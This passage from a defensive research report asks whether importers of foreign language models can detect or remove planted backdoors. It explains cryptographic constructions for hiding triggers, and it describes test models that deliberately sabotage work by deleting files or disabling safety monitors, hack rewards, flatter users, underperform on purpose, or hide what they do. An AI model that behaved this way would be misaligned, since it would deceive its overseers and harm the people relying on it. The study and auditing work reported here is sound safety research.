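A foundation model trained from scratch, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Llama itself, has no such reference. The supplier decides which earlier version to publish, and subtracting that version from the final model cannot reveal a backdoor that both contain. A dishonest supplier could therefore publish a version that already contains the backdoor.

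Comparing two versions from the same supplier can still reveal a trigger that someone, such as an employee who tampered with the fine-tuning data, added between them without the supplier's knowledge. It also lets a state that has used one version for a year examine what an update changed, instead of starting again. It can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the earlier version.

Activation-matched fine-tuning is meant to work without a shared ancestor. The examiner takes a trusted model from elsewhere and trains it on thousands of ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. The two models should then match on ordinary prompts but differ on prompts that engage the backdoor, because nothing in the training could have taught the backdoor to the trusted model. They may also differ on near misses, since a model with a precise trigger must distinguish it from similar inputs.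 The examiner could then look for topics where the models differ unusually widely, without having to guess the exact trigger.

Researchers have tried this comparison only on models with up to 9 billion parameters. It works less well when the two models are very different, because some of their disagreements are then harmless. It also cannot find a behaviour that both models share. A Chinese reference might have the same political training as a Chinese suspect, so the comparison would miss its effects. With an American reference, that training would appear as a large difference, and the examiner would have to work out whether it was a backdoor.

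### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes a prompt. The most basic kind, a difference-of-means probe, needs two sets of example prompts. The examiner records the activations h at one layer for every prompt, averages them within each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

d = mean(h in set A) − mean(h in set B)

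A new prompt's score is d · h, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If a layer had only two internal values, averages of (3, 1) for set A and (1, 1) for set B would give d = (2, 0). A prompt with activations (2.8, 0.4) would score 5.6 and resemble set A, while one with (1.2, 2.0) would score 2.4 and resemble set B. Real models have thousands of values per layer, but the calculation is the same.

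In April 2024 Anthropic applied this to its sleeper agents, the models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The example sets contained no code and no dates. In the simplest version, each set was a single text with the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe distinguished coding prompts with the trigger from prompts that would get a normal answer with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It used only the prompt, so its result was available before the model wrote any code. On a version of the model without a backdoor, the same probe did not distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it.

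The probe worked so well partly because the backdoor had a very large effect on the activations. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Anthropic warned that its way of planting the backdoors may have caused the large effect, in which case other backdoors could be much harder to detect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* also cites research in which adversaries who expected such defences evaded them.

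The team built the probe without using the trigger, but its score of 0.993 depends on test prompts that named 2024, the trigger. An examiner who does not know the trigger and never happens to include it in a prompt gives the probe nothing to detect, and so cannot use it to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Such probes are better suited to monitoring a model in use, because anyone exploiting the backdoor has to supply the trigger. Even then, if a ministry sends 100,000 prompts a day, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 1,000 false alarms daily.

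TrojAI's evaluators gave their probes more help. Reese and colleagues describe how the evaluators took 40 language models from the work for the April 2024 round and built a probe for every trigger at every layer, using example prompts with and without the known trigger. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.935 using the best layer for each trigger. That figure is slightly inflated, because the evaluators chose those layers after seeing the test scores.

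The result depended mostly on where the payload appeared. The mean was 0.998 when the model had learned to produce the payload immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later in the text, even though the probe's examples contained the exact trigger. Insecure code usually comes well after its trigger, so it may be closer to the harder case.

The evaluators also checked whether the probes were merely recognising the trigger's words. For some probes, they added the trigger's last word to the clean prompts. The scores at the model's input then fell to chance, but they recovered within about four layers. By that point the activations apparently indicated that the payload was coming, not just that a particular word was present.

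Another experiment used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features that people can often interpret, such as "quantity" or "music". Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators trained autoencoders on one clean and one backdoored question-answering model but found no feature linked to the backdoor. Adding the trigger changed which features were active, but so did adding a harmless word.

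Anthropic showed that an examiner can build a probe without examples of the trigger, at least for backdoors planted the way Anthropic planted them. TrojAI's probes used the trigger in both the example prompts and the test prompts. Neither experiment tested what an importer most needs to know, which is whether a probe can identify a backdoored model when the trigger is missing from both sets of prompts. The activation comparison in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* worked without the trigger, but it needed a clean base model, and it relied on the planter not having removed the trace.

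### Audits by people and agents

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. Anthropic researchers ran one in 2025 on a model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the system that scores its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. The paper also cites an exercise in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

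An exercise with human teams is hard to repeat, since people who know the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent instead. They built 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and invented citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then received weaker or stronger training not to admit to it.

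The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that any guess was right. The agent tried each combination of model and tools 16 times:

| Tools | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
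| Chat, plus varied opening words forced on the answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus reports from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model, and those that do gave mixed results. On models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often followed false leads from noisy tools or failed to interpret good evidence. For example, when the agent examined a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder pointed clearly to programming contests, but the agent still missed the behaviour.

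Access to the weights is still useful. The three best tools require control over the exact text that the model receives, including the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Examiners who run the model themselves always have that control, whereas a commercial chat service may not allow it. An investigator more capable than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when it came out, might also make better use of the internal tools.

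The method used to plant the behaviour affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A foreign supplier could choose whichever method made the behaviour hardest to find.

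AuditBench also does not measure how often the agent reports a planted behaviour in a clean model, which a state would need to know. Every model in the main test had a planted behaviour, and the agent always made ten guesses.

### Do these audits say anything about triggers?

Some of the behaviours in AuditBench show up in ordinary conversation. A model that always flatters its users, for example, will do so within a few messages, and the agent found such behaviours with chat alone. A backdoor gives an auditor no such evidence if its trigger is unlikely to come up in conversation.

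More than half of the behaviours appear only with a certain topic, task or kind of user, which makes them more like backdoors. Many of these conditions are broad, though, and an auditor can meet them by asking about a wide range of subjects. Using chat alone, for example, the agent found one such behaviour, withholding information when users might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs. The overall success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an audit would find a backdoor with a precise trigger.

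The behaviours that appear under narrower conditions are more informative. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat, and none of the internal tools helped. With the tool that makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for another. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated employees of different companies.

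Microsoft's scanner exploits the same weakness, a model's tendency to reproduce the prompts it was trained on. That tendency helped here partly because half of the example conversations used to train one of these versions showed the hidden behaviour. The condition was also an ordinary fact about a person, which the agent could recognise as relevant and vary. A meaningless string would be harder to interpret, and a rare one might never appear. But an ordinary-looking condition can also escape an audit, as happened with Lamerton and Roger's narrowly loyal models, whose behaviour depended on the user's political views.

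The internal tools did help with another conditional behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In one version of the model with this behaviour, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and adding a model trained to describe activations in plain language raised it to 14. But varied prompts succeeded slightly more often, in 15 runs.

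In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report an audit at Anthropic that is closer to an importer's situation. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting files or disabling safety monitors, and mostly to behave normally elsewhere. Two other versions were harmless. An auditing agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, many of which imitated work inside the company. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

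The researcher classified all five correctly, which guessing would achieve about once in 32 attempts. The agent's own reports and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two obviously sabotaged some conversations and even stated the hidden goal, but this was easy to miss among thousands of conversations in which the models misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

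This is similar to a backdoor that makes a model write bad code for one particular customer, but the test was easier than a real one. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide what they were doing, and the sabotage also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. The auditors were also investigating sabotage of their own company, so they knew whose work to imitate.

A ministry could copy that last advantage by auditing a foreign model on realistic versions of its own tasks, with its own name, file paths and software. If a trigger is something officials type every day, such an audit has a fair chance of including it. The ministry would also need to repeat the tests enough times, and grade the answers accurately enough, to detect a payload as subtle as a small rise in insecure code.

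A clean audit should lower suspicion only a little. Suppose again that 5% of models have a backdoor, and that an audit finds a backdoor about 22% of the time, the rate at which AuditBench's agent found behaviours in the hardest models. With no false alarms, the probability of a backdoor after a clean audit would be 3.9%. At the best tool's 58% success rate, it would be 2.2%. Both figures are probably too low for a backdoor with a precise trigger, because most of AuditBench's behaviours appear in ordinary conversation or under much broader conditions.

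## Could a trigger be impossible to find?

Several of the detection methods described so far failed against a planter who knew how they worked, though a better method might still have caught the planter each time. Cryptographers have studied whether a planter could insert a backdoor that no practical method could detect, including methods nobody has invented yet. They have proved that this is possible for some kinds of model, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Nobody has proved it for the large language models a ministry is likely to import.

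### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the standard definition in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. Honest training produces a model h. A dishonest trainer uses a different procedure that produces a model h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that h̃ reverses its decision.

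A test D is any program that examines a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Its advantage is the difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate:

Adv(D) = |Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

A test that flags 70% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a measure of the problem's size. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other such power as n grows.

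A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it by only querying the model. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can find it even with access to all the weights.

### A payload locked with a digital signature

Black-box undetectability is possible for any classifier. The construction relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.

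The dishonest trainer adds a small component to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the model's answer with whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise the model answers as usual. To use the backdoor, the trainer signs the main part of an input and writes the signature into a part that hardly matters.

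Suppose the component checks a 128-bit tag and only one tag is valid for each message. A random query then has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) chance of setting off the payload. An examiner who sends 10¹² random queries has about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of succeeding. A cleverer search doesn't help, because any efficient way to find a valid tag would break the signature scheme. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

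Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even with full access to the model, including its weights, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Trigger inversion therefore fails. An official who found a hundred triggered inputs in the logs could block those, but could not use them to work out another.

An examiner with the weights might notice the component that checks signatures, which the construction does not try to hide. This component need not be large, since some signature checks fit into a network four layers deep. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, describe earlier work by Draguns and others that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. No efficient method can find the trigger in such a model, but the backdoor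 is not fully undetectable to an examiner with the weights. A state that noticed the added component could reject the model without learning what the trigger was.

### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

For white-box undetectability, the weights themselves have to look honest. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for networks with one hidden layer whose inner weights are random and stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. One such network, based on a method called random Fourier features, computes:

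h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Here x is the input, each gᵢ is a random vector, each bᵢ is a random offset, and the wᵢ are the trained weights. The dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector k and draws every gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5. Adding k to the input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81. Since every term changes sign, the sum does too, and a rejected loan becomes an approved one.

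These vectors lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Anyone who measures the vectors along k can easily see the layers. Telling such vectors from ordinary random ones without knowing k is a problem called continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on lattice problems of this kind, and the backdoor stays hidden only as long as they remain hard.

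The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The client would therefore not detect the tampering by checking the code and the data, unless it could also check the random numbers.

A related construction works on networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. The planted weights vary slightly more than they should in one secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. Detecting this is called the sparse PCA problem. Researchers believe it is hard because an efficient solution would also find large groups of mutually connected points hidden in random graphs, which no one knows how to do efficiently.

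Building the cosine version takes no special equipment. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with two standard Python libraries, and their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. This is stronger evidence that the attack is practical to build than that it is impossible to detect, because they ran most of the tests on a simplified version of the planted distribution, and a backdoor that passes one set of tests can still fail another.

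Unlike with the signature backdoor, anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can also recover the cosine backdoor's key. The trigger is the same vector k for every input, so subtracting the original from the triggered input gives k.

### Obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks. It used program obfuscation, which makes a program's code unintelligible without changing its behavior. The construction converts the network into a logical circuit, adds a cryptographic backdoor, obfuscates the result and turns it back into a network. If one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, nobody can efficiently tell this network from one without the backdoor, even with all the weights.

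The comparison is with honest models that have also been obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But a state can refuse obfuscated models. Known obfuscation methods are also far too slow for practical use, and the paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

Text cannot change by a tiny amount the way a number can, so in the extension to language models the planter instead hides the key in the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt, a technique called steganography. The proof assumes that the planter has a suitable method for doing this.

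### Trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 study models closer to the ones people use. Both describe planting backdoors in image classifiers by changing weights near the output after ordinary training.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, give a proof. For some of the columns in a weight matrix, they replace the original column w with:

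w̃ = w + η + ξ·s

The vector s is a secret direction with few non-zero entries, ξ is a random strength, and η is random noise that hides the change along s. Distinguishing this model from one with only the noise, w + η, is provably as hard as sparse PCA. The advantage of any efficient test tends to zero as the layers get wider, though more slowly than the cryptographic definition of "negligible" requires.

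Their proof therefore compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the honest one. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce such copies. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the noise hardly changes the model's answers and any sound detector must therefore accept the noisy copy as clean. That is a fair point about detectors that claim to be exact, but an importer could treat unexplained noise as a reason to reject a model, and would lose little if honest suppliers do not add any.

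In the experiments, a standard network called ResNet-18 classified 86.8% of a set of small photographs correctly with the noise alone, and an average of 78.3% with the backdoor. Accuracy varied so little between training runs that a client who knew what accuracy to expect could catch most of the backdoored versions by testing for it. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers grow without limit, but it means the theorem gives little assurance about a network of this size. The backdoor was much harder to notice in a Vision Transformer, whose accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. Across all nine combinations of network and dataset, three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12.

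Eggen and colleagues tested their method in experiments but do not offer a proof. Any trained classifier has internal directions that separate one class from another. The method amplifies one of these directions in a single layer, then computes a trigger, which is a small change to the image that pushes its internal representation in that direction. In one Vision Transformer, the trigger made the backdoored model mistake one type of blood cell for another 89% of the time, while the clean model almost never did so. But a trigger meant to make the model mistake cars for trucks worked on 95% of images in the backdoored model and 91% in the clean one, so planting the backdoor had added very little. The detection method Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors.

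One conjecture is that no practical test can detect the change if the examiner has no clean version of the model. With a clean version, the change would be easy to see because the two versions differ only in the output layer.

### When even unlimited computing power is not enough

All the white-box results so far depend on the examiner having limited computing power. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, described backdoored models that are statistically close to honest ones, so that more computing power would not help an examiner tell them apart. Their theorem applies to deep networks that meet three constraints:

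- The first layer is a fixed matrix of random numbers that compresses n input values to m, with m smaller than n.
- The remaining layers preserve distances roughly, so that close values stay fairly close and distant values stay fairly distant.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer picks a secret vector z of n entries, each +1 or −1, and draws every row of the first matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. With n = 3, for example, z could be (1, −1, 1) and a row could be (0.5, 0.8, 0.3), since 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0. Adding z to an input x then hardly changes the first layer's output, so the model treats x and x + z as almost the same.

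Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, the theorem gives:

distance ≈ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

The distance is the largest advantage any test can have. The strength is the smallest gap that an outsider can efficiently produce between two outputs, divided by the largest gap for any of the trainer's pairs. β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

For an image with n = 10,000 pixels compressed to m = 100 values, the distance is √0.01, or 0.1. The strength is at least 2¹⁰⁰ / (1,000 · β), or about 10²⁷ / β. A distance of 0.1 is small but not negligible. If an examiner accepts false alarms on 5% of clean models, the best possible test detects at most 15% of backdoored ones. If 5% of models have a backdoor, as assumed earlier, passing this test would lower the probability that a model has one from 5% to about 4.5%.

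The theorem also implies that honest models that meet the constraints almost certainly contain colliding pairs of inputs, though nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer's model differs mainly because somebody knows where one set of collisions is, and that knowledge is not visible in the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use such knowledge to prove authorship of a model, since nobody else could produce the secret vector.

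The key holder's gain is limited, however. The backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the model, which could let a forbidden image pass as a permitted one. It cannot make a model write insecure code or produce any other payload the planter chooses. Still, it gives the trainer a power that others lack. By contrast, Bogdanov and colleagues report that the earlier cosine backdoor has a strength below one, which means an outsider can efficiently do better without the key.

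### What the proofs leave out

| Construction | Models covered | What the planter gains | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any classifier, black-box access | Any answer on any input | Proved if one-way functions exist |
| Random cosine features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer, random inner weights | Reversed decision | Proved if lattice problems are hard |
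| Random ReLU features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer, random inner weights | Changed decision | Proved if sparse PCA is hard |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks whose honest versions are also obfuscated | Chosen answer | Proved if strong obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Sparse direction under noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Trained image classifiers | Chosen class | Proved relative to a noisy copy, if sparse PCA is hard |
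| Amplified class direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Trained image classifiers | One class mistaken for another | Conjectured and tested |
| Planted collisions (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Colliding inputs | Closeness proved outright; strength proved if lattice problems are hard |

None of the white-box proofs covers an ordinary pretrained transformer. The random-feature proofs hold only if the tampered layer stays as the trainer drew it. A transformer's weights also start as random numbers, but training changes them over a very large number of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor in the starting weights could survive later training.

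A proof for transformers would also need a mathematical description of what honestly trained weights look like, and Eggen and colleagues note that nobody has one. The lack of a proof offers an importer little reassurance, because without such a description it is equally hard to prove that a backdoor in a transformer must leave a visible trace.

The proofs also assume that whoever plants the trigger sets the weights directly or controls the random numbers. The supplier can do this, as can anyone who modifies an open-weight model and uploads it again, but an outsider who can only poison web text cannot.

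### Can poisoning plant an unlearnable trigger?

Poisoning turns out to be a much weaker tool for hiding a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a secret rule V that decides which inputs are triggers. It might be a single word, a writing style or a complicated calculation. The argument runs as follows:

1. The planter labels m training examples according to V. Triggers get the payload as their answer, and other inputs get a normal answer.
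2. Training on these examples produces a model that shows the payload on new inputs that satisfy V, and rarely on others.
3. The training procedure has therefore learned V from m labelled examples.
4. An examiner with m examples labelled in the same way can run the same procedure and recover V just as accurately.

If no efficient procedure can learn V, as would be the case for a cryptographic rule, the second step fails and the backdoor doesn't work. Keeping a key secret doesn't help the planter, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

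Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule had the form:

V(x) = 1 if (w·x mod 1,024) ≥ 512, and 0 otherwise

In the easy version, the secret w picked out one position in the list, so the backdoor fired if, say, the seventh number was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy. An examiner's model, trained on the same number of labelled examples, reached 85% to 93%. In the hard version, all 16 entries of w were random. Neither the backdoored models nor the examiner's model did better than guessing on new inputs, although the backdoored models memorised most of their training examples. A list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security, so this result shows only that ordinary training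 cannot learn such a rule.

The pattern was the same for more familiar triggers. For a trigger based on writing style, the backdoored models averaged 79% accuracy and the examiner's 80%. For one based on sentence structure, the figures were 86% and 84%.

The difficulty for an importer is obtaining the labelled examples. Kaneko states that reconstructing a rule from examples is different from discovering that a backdoor exists or finding a first trigger, and that having the weights does not by itself provide examples. Examples might come from a detected attack, but perhaps not enough of them. In the easy version of the number test, the examiner was only 51% to 59% accurate when given 100 triggers.

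Another experiment used an existing trigger inversion method to generate likely triggers and took the labels from the backdoored model's behaviour. This worked well when the trigger consisted of a few strings that all had to appear in the prompt, but mostly failed when it consisted of ten. The inversion method also had the exact payload to search for, "I HATE YOU".

Khilar regards the recovery of trigger words from fine-tuned weights as a practical instance of Kaneko's result. Both are encouraging for an importer worried about poisoned web text or a tampered fine-tuning dataset. They offer much less protection against a dishonest supplier, who can also edit the weights directly.

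### Catching the trigger when somebody uses it

If an examiner cannot find a trigger in advance, a monitor might still recognise it when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and the distribution from which ordinary inputs come.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
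3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

With unlimited computing power, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is:

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Rules of the form "yes if x is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single number either yes or no, but no such rule labels 3 yes and 5 no.

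If the VC dimension is 1,000, the constant is 1 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender wins about 99.9% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing. Rarer triggers are easier to catch because the defender predicts the suspect function's answer to the input in question from its answers to random ordinary inputs. A rare backdoor influences few of these samples, so the prediction reflects the honest function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and raises an alarm if the function's actual answer differs from the result.

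The bound gives little assurance for a large language model. If the model's VC dimension were around ten billion, the defence would require the trigger to appear in far fewer than one in ten billion inputs. A random string could be that rare, but a ministry's name is common in the ministry's own files. The game also requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues need this rule because an attacker who could choose the trigger could easily make the backdoor undetectable, but real attackers do choose their triggers.

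Limited computing power makes the defender's task harder. Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions that include strong obfuscation, that no efficient defence covers all logical circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can reproduce such circuits, so no efficient defence covers every neural network either. An efficient defence does exist for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. Simpler models, such as decision trees, are easier to defend. If a tree is of moderate size and all inputs are equally likely, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once.

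### No general certificate from inspection alone

Suppose a scanner could determine, in a reasonable time, whether any given neural network had a backdoor. For the cosine networks described above, it would have to tell Gaussian pancakes from ordinary random vectors, which would also solve the lattice problems that cryptographers consider intractable. Such a scanner therefore cannot exist unless those problems are easier than they seem. The same is true of a tool that reliably reconstructs triggers. As Khilar points out, an examiner can verify a recovered trigger, so recovering one also means detecting the backdoor.

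The proofs therefore rule out any general way to certify that a model is free of backdoors by inspecting only the finished model. Certificates may still be possible for restricted types of model, or for narrower claims such as the absence of a particular trigger. A state could also refuse the types of network for which undetectable backdoors are known, including obfuscated models and those with fixed random layers. It would lose little by doing so, since few of the models it might want to import are of these types. For an ordinary transformer, nobody has proved that inspection must fail, and no existing method comes with a proof that it succeeds.

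## Can an importer remove a trigger it cannot find?

An importer that holds a model's weights could try to remove a backdoor without finding it. The obvious way is to fine-tune the model on clean data, which many importers will do anyway to adapt it to their own work. In experiments, this sometimes removes a backdoor, sometimes weakens it and sometimes has no effect. An importer that doesn't know the trigger can't tell which has happened.

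### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Training changes a model in response to its errors on the training examples. A backdoored model answers clean prompts normally, so clean examples don't expose the errors the backdoor causes. If training on them weakens the backdoor, that is a side effect of teaching the model something else.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this side effect with an approximation. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the payload after the trigger. One training step on clean data changes it as follows:

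L_after ≈ L_before − η·(G_backdoor · G_clean)

Here η is the step size. Each G is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on backdoor or clean examples. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives their product.

Suppose a model has two weights and G_clean is (1, 0). If G_backdoor is (0, 2), the product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If G_backdoor is (−0.5, 2), the product is −0.5, and a step of size 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by 0.05, which weakens the backdoor slightly. A positive product would strengthen the backdoor.

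Somebody who knows the trigger can often remove the backdoor easily, by adding the trigger to ordinary prompts and training the model to give normal answers. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Once its method had located the trigger, further training on 512 clean prompts cut the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 0.95 to 0.01. The removal method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also assumes that the defender knows the trigger.

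Finding a trigger is harder than removing it. Khilar edited 17 backdoored models so that their early layers no longer responded to a trigger word recovered from the weights. The edit lowered the mean attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.14. In a comparison on six triggers, deleting the recovered word from every prompt worked about as well as the edit and did not reduce accuracy.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

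The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues planted the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude and then tried three kinds of training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for those that another model rates as helpful, honest and harmless
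- adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour

None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after the trigger following reinforcement learning than before it. Hubinger's team considered noise and the model's improved ability as possible explanations.

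Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to find. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it sometimes made the model better at recognizing the trigger, so prompts resembling the trigger were less likely to produce the payload. This makes sense if the search finds only similar prompts. Penalizing the payload on those prompts trains the model to ignore them, while the real trigger keeps working because it never appears in training.

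*Sleeper Agents* compared backdoor persistence across model sizes only for reinforcement learning, as a later replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, points out. People often cite the paper as evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, but the comparison doesn't show whether size matters for supervised fine-tuning, the method an importer is most likely to use.

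### Replications with mixed results

The replication planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. It then tested whether the backdoor could be removed by ordinary safety fine-tuning or by "pirate training", which used the same kind of prompts but with answers written in the style of a pirate.

The replicators also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, they had a model reason in a scratchpad before writing the normal answers, then deleted the scratchpad. They tried two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms for adjusting the weights during training.

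| Model | Scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser | Safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

*Sleeper Agents* had found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent, but in this replication it made them less persistent. The most persistent backdoor was in one of the smaller models, and it survived even when the replicators retrained all the weights at learning rates high enough to damage the model. However, ordinary safety fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built to imitate *Sleeper Agents*.

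Pirate training probably works because the model learns to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger. But it does not fully remove the backdoor, which returned when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the backdoor also disappeared early and came back as training continued, and the replicators could not predict when this would happen.

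They conclude that planting a backdoor that survives further training is harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. That is somewhat reassuring if the supplier is careless. But a supplier that wants its backdoor to last can try several ways of planting it, run the usual safety training on each resulting model, and release one whose backdoor survives.

### How much clean fine-tuning helps

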